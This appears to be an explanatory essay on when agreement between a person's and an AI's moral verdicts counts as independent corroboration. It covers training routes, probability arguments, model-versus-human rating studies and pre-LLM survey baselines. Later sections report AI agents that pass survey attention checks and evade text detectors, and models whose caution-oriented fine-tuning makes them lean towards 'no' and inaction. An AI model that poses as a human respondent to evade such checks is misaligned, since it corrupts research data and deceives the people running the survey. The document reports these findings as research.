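# Testing whether human and AI value judgments are independent

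## When does agreement between a person and an AI count as corroboration?

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. People ask them moral questions, and the answers often match what people already think. Suppose a woman reads about egg farming and concludes that it is wrong to keep hens in cages too small to spread their wings in. She then asks an LLM without giving her own view, and it also answers that the practice is wrong. She may now feel more confident. Whether she has good reason to depends on how the model reached its answer and, less obviously, on how she reached hers.

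Agreement between a person and an AI gives further reason to believe a judgment if neither took it from the other or from a common source. But the model may be repeating what similar people have written, or the person may have picked up the view from an article that an AI drafted. This is shared-source agreement, and the person has in effect heard one opinion twice. Researchers face the same problem on a larger scale, since they commonly use agreement with human judgments to measure how well a model's values fit those of people. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) found that even matching verdicts can rest on different moral grounds.

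Here, a model's "judgment" means the verdict in its output, whatever process produced it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "facsimile problem" in which it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. According to UAB, a university where one of them works, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities argue in *Nature* that current tests do not prove moral competence. Independence is a different property from competence. A thermometer can provide independent evidence of the temperature even though it does not reason. A careful thinker who got every premise from another person's newspaper adds little to what that person already knows.

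### How human judgments enter a model

In pretraining, the largest stage of building an LLM, the model learns to predict text from documents. Given the opening of a sentence, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The datasets for leading systems hold an immense number of examples from across the internet, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Datasets that large contain sermons, court rulings, advice columns and arguments about battery cages, so a model that predicts them well has to capture which acts people condemn, and in what words. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies that identified moral categories from a model's internal activity. These findings suggest that a model can form moral abstractions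 through statistical learning from text, without explicit moral teaching.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns the base model into a useful assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on questions paired with suitable answers. In preference optimization, it trains on pairs of answers to the same question, where people have marked one answer as better, and it becomes more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones. Developers also write principles to guide post-training. Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub that it post-trained its model Claude Opus 5.5 towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

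Such principles can come from the public as well as from a company's staff. Anthropic (2023) asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which the company turned into 75 principles for training a model. One of them reads "Choose the response that is the least dangerous or hateful." A model trained on that list is expected to agree with many Americans about hateful speech, since Americans' votes helped to produce the list.

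A fairly small set of post-training examples can change a model's stance substantially. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on two popular datasets and tracked their answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between people and an earlier chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, nearly all of it within the first tenth of the training steps. Training the same base model on the other dataset, Alpaca, hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer (0.01) but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. Standard preference optimization afterwards changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed much the same values.

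The neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, the chatbot in the WildChat conversations, which tended not to take sides. Part of one model's stance had passed into another's. So if the woman asks a second LLM about her hens and it agrees with the first, that agreement may be weaker evidence than she thinks.

### Independence, given the truth

Call the woman's verdict A and the model's verdict B, and let T stand for whether the practice really is wrong. The two verdicts are conditionally independent given T if

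P(A,B|T) = P(A|T) × P(B|T)

both when the practice is wrong and when it is not. For someone who already knew whether the practice was wrong, hearing the woman's verdict would then be no help in guessing the model's. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Independent Opinions?*, call this state-conditional independence. It is the assumption behind Condorcet's jury theorem, a classical result on voting: if voters are independent in this sense and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes more and more reliable as their number grows.

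Verdicts can be correlated and still meet the condition. Suppose that each source answers "wrong" with probability 0.8 if a practice is wrong and 0.2 if it is not, that half of all the practices are wrong, and that the condition holds. Both sources answer "wrong" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on a wrong practice and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 on an acceptable one, which averages to 34% across all practices. By the same calculation, both answer "not wrong" another 34% of the time, so they agree in 68% of cases, compared with 50% if each answered by tossing a coin. They agree that often because both tend to be right. A high rate of agreement between people and models therefore does not prove that either took its views from the other.

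How much the woman should learn from the model's answer depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable some evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Her own verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so it should move someone who starts at 50% (odds of 1 to 1) to 80% (odds of 4 to 1). The model's verdict has the same ratio. If it is conditionally independent of hers, the ratios multiply to 4 × 4 = 16, which raises the odds to 16 to 1 (94%).

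If the model instead just copies her verdict, its answer is certain to match hers whether or not the practice is wrong. Given her verdict, the copy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the total stays at 4 and the probability at 80%. The same two answers would make the probability fourteen percentage points higher if the verdicts were independent, but the answers alone aren't enough to tell which case it is.

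*Integrating dependent evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2018) uses the same figures for two experts who investigate whether sabotage caused a plane crash. The probability of sabotage is again 80% after one report and 94% after two independent reports, but it is 90% when one expert has seen the other's report and still exercises some judgment. Real cases of human and AI agreement presumably also involve partial dependence, which makes the calculation more complicated.

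Agreement between independent sources counts as corroboration only if each source is somewhat reliable. If each said "wrong" half the time whatever the truth, each likelihood ratio would be 1 and so would their product. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, reports the general result that agreement alone does not raise the probability of what witnesses say, and that each witness needs some credibility of its own. The 0.8 and 0.2 above are assumptions, since ethics has no answer key against which anyone could score the woman or the model. The methods for testing independence can therefore at best show how much the second verdict adds to the first, for a given level of trust in each.

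### The routes by which verdicts become dependent

Dietrich and Spiekermann derive independence from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. State-conditional independence holds if no opinion causes another and the truth is the only cause the opinions share. It can fail because one party influenced the other or because something besides the truth influenced both. Keeping the parties apart prevents only the first of these problems. *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* similarly argues that people who report a miracle can lack the independence that would make their combined testimony strong, even if they never colluded.

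For a person and an LLM, the broadest route runs from human text to the model. The text can contain the verdict itself, as with thousands of web pages describing battery cages as cruel. It can also contain only indirect evidence from which a model can work out the verdict, such as a veterinary paper on bone fractures in caged birds and an essay on why needless pain is bad. Picking up a stated verdict is copying in the plain sense, but a model that reaches the verdict by combining the paper and the essay has done something closer to what the woman did.

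Human values also reach a model through developers' principles and human ratings, a narrower but more deliberate route. A company's staff may write that the model should care about animal welfare, or raters may prefer answers that express concern for animals. The model's verdict on the cages could then reflect the views of a few hundred people the woman has never heard of, and an investigator who searched only the pretraining text would miss their influence.

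AI output also influences people. Contact with it, called AI exposure, is direct when someone uses a chatbot and indirect when AI-written or AI-assisted material reaches them through a newspaper, a teacher or a friend. Bhatia and colleagues note that conversations with LLMs could shape individual choices and public debate as people come to rely on them more. If a chatbot's summary of egg farming prompted the woman's reflections, her verdict may be a copy of the AI's.

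The last source of agreement is a set of causes common to both parties. The facts about hens are the same for the woman and for the people whose writing trained the model. They also share an evolved readiness to be troubled by an animal in distress, and much of the same older culture, including its proverbs and religious teaching about how to treat animals. The model has no evolved sympathies of its own, so human biology and culture reach it only through people's writing and ratings, which are the text and post-training routes. They are still listed separately because they would produce agreement between the woman and the model even if she had read none of its training text and no AI had ever influenced her.

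Together, the arrows form a loop in which people write, a model learns from their writing, and people read the model's output and write again. Anthropic states that the training data for Claude Opus 5.5 includes both user data and text generated by other models. The usual causal diagrams do not allow loops. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) discusses this limitation for networks of people who talk to one another. One way around it is to use dated human judgments, since a 2026 model cannot have influenced a moral judgment that someone recorded in 2010, though the judgment can have influenced the model.

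Researchers could try to close or measure these routes in four ways. They could use a pre-LLM baseline of human moral judgments, recorded before LLMs could have influenced people, or question people today who have had little exposure to AI. The other two methods examine the model. Training-data attribution estimates which training documents are responsible for an output. Training-data ablation retrains the model without a class of texts and compares it with a model trained on everything.

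| Method | Human text to model | Principles and ratings to model | AI output to people | Common causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LLM baseline | Open | Open | Closed, if the records are old enough | Open |
| People with little AI exposure | Open | Open | Reduced | Open |
| Training-data attribution | Estimated | Estimated only if the search covers post-training data | Open | Open |
| Training-data ablation | Partly closed | Closed only if the removal covers post-training data | Open | Closed only where the cause reached the model through the removed text |

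Methods that select people guard against the model's influence on the human verdict. Respondents to a 2010 survey, for example, did not get their views from a chatbot. But a chatbot may have got its views from them, and the survey may be in its training data. Methods that examine training address this second kind of influence. Covering both directions requires a method of each kind, and even then the last column remains mostly unresolved.

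### Shared evidence and shared bias

Not all common causes are equally harmful. Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish causes that are relevant to the question from causes that are not. Fingerprints in a court case are relevant, so people who rely on the same fingerprints share evidence. Their example of an irrelevant cause is sunny weather, which gives jurors a shared bias by making them all see more good in the defendant.

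Agreement based on shared evidence still carries weight, though less than agreement based on separate evidence. Pilditch and colleagues (2025) describe a case where two friends, Alex and Jessie, both predict a storm. A weather report is right 80% of the time, and the friends make some errors in passing on what they saw (the paper's results fit an accuracy of 80% here too). One friend's prediction raises the probability of a storm from 50% to 68%. The second friend's prediction raises it to 82% if they saw different reports and to 76% if they saw the same one. Even when they saw the same report, the second prediction helps because it makes it less likely that the first friend misread the report. A hundred friends who had all seen the same report could make its content certain, but the probability of a storm would still not exceed 80%, because the report itself is wrong 20% of the time.

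If a person and an AI model agree about keeping hens in cages, but both rely on the same few studies of how caged birds behave, their agreement is some evidence that neither misunderstood the studies and no evidence that the studies were sound. Dietrich and Spiekermann generalize this point in a jury theorem. They divide problems into easy ones, where the shared evidence and circumstances favour the truth, and hard ones, where these mislead, as when a team of doctors relies on a pregnancy test that has given a false negative. As the group grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the proportion of problems that are easy, rather than certainty. The same limit applies to asking fifty models about the cages, or fifty people who have read the same articles.

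If two judges share a bias, the second verdict can add no evidence. For example, the woman and the model might both follow a convention about what decent people condemn, each with 80% fidelity. Suppose the convention condemns half of all practices and is as likely to condemn an acceptable one as a wrong one. They will both say "wrong" 34% of the time and both say "not wrong" 34% of the time, so they will agree in 68% of cases, just like the two reliable and independent judges above. Yet their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and someone who started at 50% should stay there. No one can distinguish these two situations from a table of verdicts alone, however many practices it covers. That requires information about where the verdicts came from, or an independent check on which are correct.

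A body of text usually contains both evidence and bias. The internet has good veterinary research on hens, but it also has a lot of writing by campaigners, who post more than farmers do, and centuries of writing by people who ate eggs and so had a reason not to think about how hens were treated. An investigator who established that a model's judgment came from human text would still have to ask whether the text had contributed evidence, bias or both.

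### What "correct" can mean

The reasoning so far assumes there is a fact, T, about whether caging hens is wrong. Moral realists accept that assumption. Hassan, writing in *The Journal of Ethics*, describes realism as the view that moral judgments can be true or false, that some are true, and that their truth does not depend on human perceptions, attitudes or practices. For a realist, the calculations can be read literally, and corroboration raises the probability that caging hens is in fact wrong.

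The simplest of Dietrich and Spiekermann's diagrams has an arrow from the truth to each opinion, but moral facts may not cause anything. Another of their examples shows how opinions can track a fact that did not cause them. Jurors learn that a defendant bought cyanide. The purchase made the poisoning possible and also makes the jurors suspect it, so their opinions track the defendant's guilt. The suffering of hens could have the same role as the purchase, since it may both make the practice wrong and lead people to condemn it. In that case, though, holding fixed whether the practice is wrong no longer makes the verdicts independent. Among practices that are wrong, the woman and the model will both be more likely to condemn those whose victims suffer visibly.

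Other philosophers deny that there are moral truths of the realist's kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* lists nihilism and relativism among the alternatives. A nihilist thinks that no practice is really wrong and so gives T a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by 16. A relativist has to say whose standards T refers to before calculating its probability. Sauer (2019) argues in *The Argument from Agreement* that agreement can even count against realism, because people should disagree a good deal about moral facts if those facts exist independently of minds, but they actually disagree rather little.

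Someone who rejects moral truth can still ask whether people would accept, after reflection and with the relevant facts before them, that caging hens is wrong. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that realists and their opponents could agree on where human reflection would lead and differ only on whether to call the result the truth. The arithmetic works for this question too, provided that people's actual opinions don't determine which opinion is correct, a condition set by Dietrich and Spiekermann. If "wrong" meant "what most people now say is wrong", an opinion poll would settle the matter and there would be nothing to corroborate. But what people would accept on reflection is a separate fact, and their present opinions can be mistaken about it.

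Changing the question changes which influences count as bias. For a realist, an evolved tenderness towards suffering animals is suspect until there is some reason to think that it tracks the moral facts. But if the question is what human beings would accept on reflection, and the tenderness would survive reflection, then it is part of the answer, and a model that has absorbed it from human writing provides relevant information. The model may also have absorbed the considered views of many people the woman will never meet, so it draws on a wider sample than her own view. Influence from the model on the person is still a problem. If her view of the cages came from a chatbot, her agreement with the chatbot is poor evidence of what she would have concluded by herself.

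## What does the agreement itself reveal about its source?

A teacher who suspects that one pupil copied another's essay starts by comparing the two. An investigator could likewise look for signs of copying in a model's moral answers before finding out how its developers trained it. Published evaluations provide plenty of material. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate LLMs on ethics, and report that this work focuses mainly on whether models can match human judgments.

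### How close is the match?

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared people's average moral ratings with those of text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The 464 scenarios came from five published papers and ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. After receiving a few examples with human ratings, the model rated each scenario on a scale from very immoral to very moral. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the human averages, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relationship.

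The researchers also checked whether the model had memorised the scenarios, according to *How are those AI participants doing anyway?*, by looking at how it auto-completed text from an opening fragment. This check can show that a model has stored a scenario word for word, but not that it has learned from thousands of other texts that yelling at waiters is rude. Dillion and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation, that the fit is close because moral judgments depend heavily on features a model may easily detect, such as an intentional act, some damage and a vulnerable victim.

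Two sets of ratings can correlate perfectly and still differ. If people rate three acts at −1, 0 and 1 and a model rates them at −3, 0 and 3, the correlation is 1 even though the ratings differ on two of the three acts. Matthew Grizzard led a study that compared the ratings of 940 people on 60 situations with those of text-davinci-003 and the later GPT-4o. The correlations were again high, but Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports clear gaps in 52 of the 60 situations. One model used only nine different scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values.

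A high correlation, like a high rate of agreement, is weak evidence of copying, because any two raters who can tell terrible acts from admirable ones will produce one.

### Same verdict, different reasons

Reasons might reveal more than verdicts about where the agreement comes from. Machidon and five co-authors chose 500 items from ETHICS, a public set of moral questions, with 100 from each of five areas: everyday morality, duties, justice, overall welfare and character. Three people from a pool of five judged each item, and so did seven models. In the first three areas, both the people and the models also picked reasons from a fixed list. The three strongest models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the majority human verdict on 88% to 89% of items.

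The reasons matched less well. On everyday morality, respondents could pick several principles, such as harm, respect or keeping promises. The overlap between two respondents is the number of principles both picked, divided by the number that at least one picked. It averaged 0.35 between a person and a model, 0.42 between two people, and 0.69 between two of the strongest models. People differ so much from one another that the gap between people and models is smaller than it first looks. The high overlap among the strongest models suggests that they learned their moral vocabulary from similar material.

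In one item, a driver refuses to pay cash at a toll booth "because I stole this car." All three people and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, but every model marked it as morally wrong.

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared verdicts with attributed motives. In their scenario, a physician discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of people (125 and 742) had rated the physician's character and motives on six-point scales in earlier research, and five models now did the same. The models' average character ratings for the four versions correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with those of the smaller group, though four averages are very few to correlate. The table shows how the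 ratings changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

| Rating of the physician | People | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Hostility to a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of the physician for speaking up, but they also suspected more hostility and didn't think the physician wanted to help any more. Every model, however, gave the physician who spoke up a higher rating for wanting to help.

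Agreement between people and models would be stronger evidence if these reasons produced the verdicts, because the two would then have reached the same conclusions by partly separate routes. But both teams warn that the reasons a model gives may not be what shaped its output, just as a pupil who copies an answer can make up the working afterwards. Another of Machidon's items strengthens that doubt. Someone who should soon walk the dog refuses "because I walked him yesterday." Several models again chose "morally wrong", although the excuse involves nothing like a theft. They may use that label more freely than people do.

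The whistleblower ratings are numbers, so a difference in prose style cannot explain them. But they could still come from a habit of describing anyone who acts well very favorably, which would raise the scores for helpfulness and lower those for self-interest and hostility, much as in the table. Wu and Dreher also found that 45% to 71% of responses, depending on the model, gave the maximum score on all three questions about duty.

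A stronger test is to change the fact a reason refers to and see whether the verdict changes too. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) did this with 30 of the scenarios from Dillion and colleagues. One described a person who cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which people rated at −2.94 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini at −3.90. Changing "shame" to "shave" raised the human rating to 0.48 but barely moved the model's, to −3.82. People also stopped objecting to closing an elevator door on an elderly neighbour when the scenario replaced the neighbour with an elderly mosquito, but the model still objected.

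In these cases the model's verdict seems to have depended on the familiar wording rather than on what made the act wrong, as one would expect if the original match came from text. But the model responded to other changes. When "broke the hand of a wounded combatant" became "took the hand", its rating rose by 1.35 points, slightly more than the human rating did. GPT-4o-mini is also a small and fairly old model, and newer ones may be more sensitive to such changes in meaning.

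### Shared mistakes

When the original of a work is lost, scholars have long used errors to work out how the surviving manuscripts are related. Two manuscripts that share the correct word may have got it through separate lines of copying, but two that share an odd mistake probably descend from an earlier copy that contained it. Publishers of directories and maps have used the same principle to catch copying, by planting false entries. In *Feist v. Rural*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1991, a telephone company had put fictitious listings in its directory, and four of them turned up in a competitor's.

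Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared right answers. Suppose each question on a quiz has five options, and a pupil working alone picks the right one with probability 0.8 and each wrong one with probability 0.05. Two pupils working separately both pick the right answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the second pupil copies the first, the probability is 0.8, so a shared right answer is only 0.8/0.64 = 1.25 times as probable under copying. They both pick a particular wrong answer with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 if they work separately and 0.05 if one copies, so that result is 20 times as probable under copying. Three such shared mistakes are 8,000 times as probable under copying, while three shared right answers are about twice as probable.

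In each case, the ratio is 1 divided by the probability that a pupil working alone would give that answer, so only an unusual mistake gives a high ratio. If 16% of pupils working alone would choose a tempting wrong option, the ratio drops to about 6. A shared mistake also doesn't show who copied whom, or whether both copied from a third pupil.

The test is hard to apply in ethics because there is no answer key. The woman and the model both condemn battery cages, with the same 0.8 and 0.2 as before. If cages are wrong, their shared verdict is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as probable under copying as under independence. If cages are acceptable, both have made the same mistake and the ratio is 1/0.2 = 5. How strongly their agreement suggests copying therefore depends on whether caging hens is wrong, which is the question she hoped the model would help her answer.

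Looking for rare verdicts instead of mistaken ones does not solve this problem. The belief that slavery is wrong was once unusual in many societies, and two people who held it may each have seen something that their neighbours had missed.

### Biases in place of mistakes

When two answers contradict each other, at least one must be mistaken, whatever the truth about ethics. An example in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* involves someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A respondent answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help, although both questions describe the same choice. Inconsistencies like this could substitute for the known mistakes that the test requires, if people and models share them.

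The example illustrates a finding by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In dilemmas that set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models favoured doing nothing over acting (omission bias) more strongly than the people did. In a second experiment, with 474 people, they repeated that result and found that most of the models, unlike the people, also leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded.

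So people do not share the clearest mistake. They are more likely to share omission bias, but it may not be a mistake, since many people and some philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. People do not always show it, either. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that when Cheung and colleagues used everyday dilemmas from Reddit, the models showed both biases and the human participants showed neither.

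*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured omission bias in 13 models with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the question is whether the driver will have the friend kill it. In the second, the friend is about to kill it anyway, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend. Answering "no" to both leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die quickly in the second. The rate of answering "no" to both ranged from 6% of cases (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 55% (Gemma 3 12B), and was 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

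These rates cannot show that the models inherited a human bias. No people took the test, and doing nothing always meant answering "no", so a model that leans towards "no" would get the same score as one that prefers inaction. The bias is also weak evidence of its source because it can change with the wording and format of the prompt. Asking eight of the models to think step by step cut their average rate from 30% to 14%, though they then chose to intervene in both versions more often. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

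*Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and models share a bias toward assigning more blame for a crash when the car drives itself. To reduce the chance that a model had already seen the case, the researchers wrote a new one in which a vehicle swerves to avoid another car and kills a pedestrian. On a ten-point scale, 259 Chinese participants gave an average blame rating of 6.73 when the vehicle drove itself and 5.24 when a person was driving. GPT-4's averages were 6.72 and 3.80.

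Because the scenario was new, GPT-4 probably hadn't copied a verdict on that particular crash, but it could still have picked up a general suspicion of driverless cars from human writing. Chu and colleagues think the cause may be something else, partly because GPT-4 didn't fully match people's judgments. In earlier scenarios with driverless cars, Americans had rated the car's action as more intentional than a human driver's, while GPT-4 rated it as less intentional. They add that the harsher judgment may be justified, since it could be right to hold new technology to a higher standard. The shared bias is therefore another judgment that people and GPT-4 agree on without our knowing whether it is correct.

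Even if people and models shared a definite mistake, that would not show how the models acquired it. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that both of the models' biases probably arise when developers turn a model into a chatbot. A company that trains a model to be cautious could make it prefer inaction, even if the model had not learned that preference from the people it resembles. Different mistakes would not show independence either. Scribes add their own errors to what they copy, and a model that learned its moral views from people could likewise acquire a habit of saying "no" that none of them had.

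Consistency does not reveal the source either. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) asked 39 models five moral questions over 161 rounds, each time restricting the combinations of answers they could give. Seven models were consistent enough to pass a statistical test at the 5% level, as if they had fairly stable moral preferences. Seror notes that this consistency may reflect imitation and that the method cannot identify its source. A good enough imitator will reproduce people's reasons and biases along with their verdicts. To judge how surprising a shared answer is, an investigator needs evidence, beyond the answers being compared, of how often people with no connection to the model would give it.

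## Can moral surveys from before large language models serve as a clean baseline?

People who answered a moral question before LLMs existed cannot have taken their answer from one. Survey archives hold many such dated answers. Researchers already use old answers as a human standard. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, for example, compared LLM text with what people wrote in three studies that predate ChatGPT, and found the LLM text more uniform and more positive. Old surveys can also show how often people give a particular answer when no AI has influenced them.

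### The main records

The broadest record is the World Values Survey, which began in 1981. In its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, 93,728 people in 64 countries took part, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). In the moral section, respondents rate 19 kinds of conduct, including divorce, euthanasia, taking a bribe and cheating on taxes, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that most questions stay functionally the same from wave to wave, so researchers can follow a country's views over decades.

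The General Social Survey, which covers only the United States, goes back to 1972 and has long included questions on abortion, sex outside marriage and the death penalty. Its 2022 round had 3,544 respondents from a random sample of American homes, as Huang and Lee (2026) describe in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked people in 39 countries eight moral questions in 2013. Respondents said whether conduct such as drinking alcohol or getting a divorce was morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue.

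Academic researchers created two other records. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment that began in 2016, visitors chose who should die when a self-driving car's brakes failed. People from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million of these choices before the researchers published their results in 2018. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire dates from 2011 and has 30 scored items. People rate how relevant 15 considerations are to right and wrong, and they agree or disagree with 15 moral statements. Their answers yield scores for five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

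### Where to set the cutoff

OpenAI released GPT-3, an early LLM that could write long and fairly convincing passages, in June 2020. It released ChatGPT, the first LLM with a mass audience, on 30 November 2022. The earlier date is the safer cutoff but excludes a good deal of recent data. Between the two dates, LLM output reached mainly developers and the users of a few writing tools, so it is unlikely to have influenced moral opinions from 2021 much.

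Pew's 2013 data, the Moral Machine results and the early moral-foundations data precede the releases of both GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey began before GPT-3's release and ended after it, though a researcher could keep only the countries where interviews ended before the release. The 2022 General Social Survey runs up to the release of ChatGPT. Huang and Lee used two vaccine questions from its online follow-on, which was open only to people who had finished their main interview before 30 November 2022. Some of them may have completed the follow-on after ChatGPT came out. The General Social Survey's combined data file covers 1972 to 2024, so anyone who wants a pre-LLM baseline has to select answers by date.

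### Why newer answers are suspect

AI can affect a survey by shaping respondents' opinions beforehand or by producing their answers during it. Researchers have mostly measured the second, because it leaves traces such as pasted text.

Early estimates of AI use among online study participants were high. One study reviewed in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, used an LLM to summarise text. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) cites a 2024 sample from Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, in which 34.3% said they had used AI on open-ended questions.

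Xu and Malkin surveyed people about drones in July and August 2025 and flagged those who admitted using an LLM or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from 928 Prolific participants at about the same time and found that roughly 9% gave answers consistent with AI help or other outsourcing, despite measures to deter it. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Xu and Malkin treat the 45% as an upper bound, since people also copy text for other reasons.

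A newer worry is that AI agents could complete whole surveys on their own. Westwood built one that answered consistently as an invented person and passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) report that the accuracy of existing detectors of machine-written text fell towards chance against such agents, although behavioural clues helped identify them. Neither result shows how common these agents are. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing a few checks is much easier than maintaining an account on a platform that tracks its members over time. One of the five authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

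Two studies from 2026 tried to estimate how many online survey respondents are AI agents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and flagged 11% to 16% of those on Mechanical Turk, but no more than 1% on any other platform. The flagged answers looked more like those of scripted bots than of LLMs. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific paid for the study, and outside researchers cannot check its detection tool.

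In October 2026, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues published higher figures in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave their tests to 211 people in person to measure how often real humans fail. In this group, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests that worked best, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 19.6% on Qualtrics and 41% on Mechanical Turk. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant. The results consistently show a severe problem on Mechanical Turk and a much smaller one on the better platforms, but its size on platforms in between is still uncertain.

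Including flagged answers can change the result of a moral survey. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys, and the average rating was 2.47 among flagged respondents and 1.04 among the rest. Removing the flagged answers lowered the Mechanical Turk average from 2.33 to 1.22. The flagged ratings may still reflect the respondents' own values rather than a model's, since people who hand a survey to an AI presumably think it acceptable to do so.

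Multiple-choice answers may contain less AI output than written ones. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67.4% of the suspected LLM users passed a simple comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others. Three leading chatbots all answered it correctly, so the suspected users probably answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, without much care. If so, AI users may affect a multiple-choice survey more by adding noise through careless answers than by adding a model's moral views.

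*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* points out that supervised interviews carry less risk of this kind. An interviewer who visits people at home can be sure that no bot is answering. But the interviewer cannot tell whether a respondent's view of euthanasia came from a chatbot conversation last month, and keystroke records would not reveal it either. The same paper raises the question of when AI's involvement should count as part of normal human thinking instead of contamination. Counting it that way may be reasonable in a study of what people now believe, but it does not help test whether human and AI judgments are independent, because that test has to detect AI's influence.

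### What an old survey rules out

Large language models cannot have influenced answers to a survey taken before they existed, which screening cannot guarantee for a survey taken today. A researcher can also use the old survey's figures to judge how strongly a match between a person and a model today suggests that the person copied the model. As with the pupils' shared mistakes, a match is stronger evidence of copying when the answer is rare. If 10% of people gave an unusual answer in 2010, and a person and a model both give it now, the match is ten times as likely if the person copied the model as if they did not, provided that opinion has not changed for other reasons.

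This calculation does not work in the other direction, because no survey of people can show what the model would have answered without training on human text. That text may include the survey itself, since anyone can download the World Values Survey's questions and results, and newspaper articles and academic papers repeat them. Libovický (2026) mentions in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* that some researchers have deliberately trained models on the survey's answers to adapt the models to different cultures.

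A model that was not trained on a survey could still have learned the respondents' views from other writing. People who told an interviewer in 2010 that divorce was acceptable lived in a society where novelists, judges and advice columnists wrote about divorce at length, and the model's training data probably includes a good deal of that writing.

### How closely models match the surveys

If models had absorbed the survey results, they should reproduce them well. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, compared 20 models with World Values Survey and Pew data. When they could see a model's word probabilities, they checked whether it gave a higher probability to a sentence such as "In Germany, divorce is always justifiable" or to the same sentence with "never" in place of "always". For OpenAI's chat models,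 they asked for a rating from −1 to 1.

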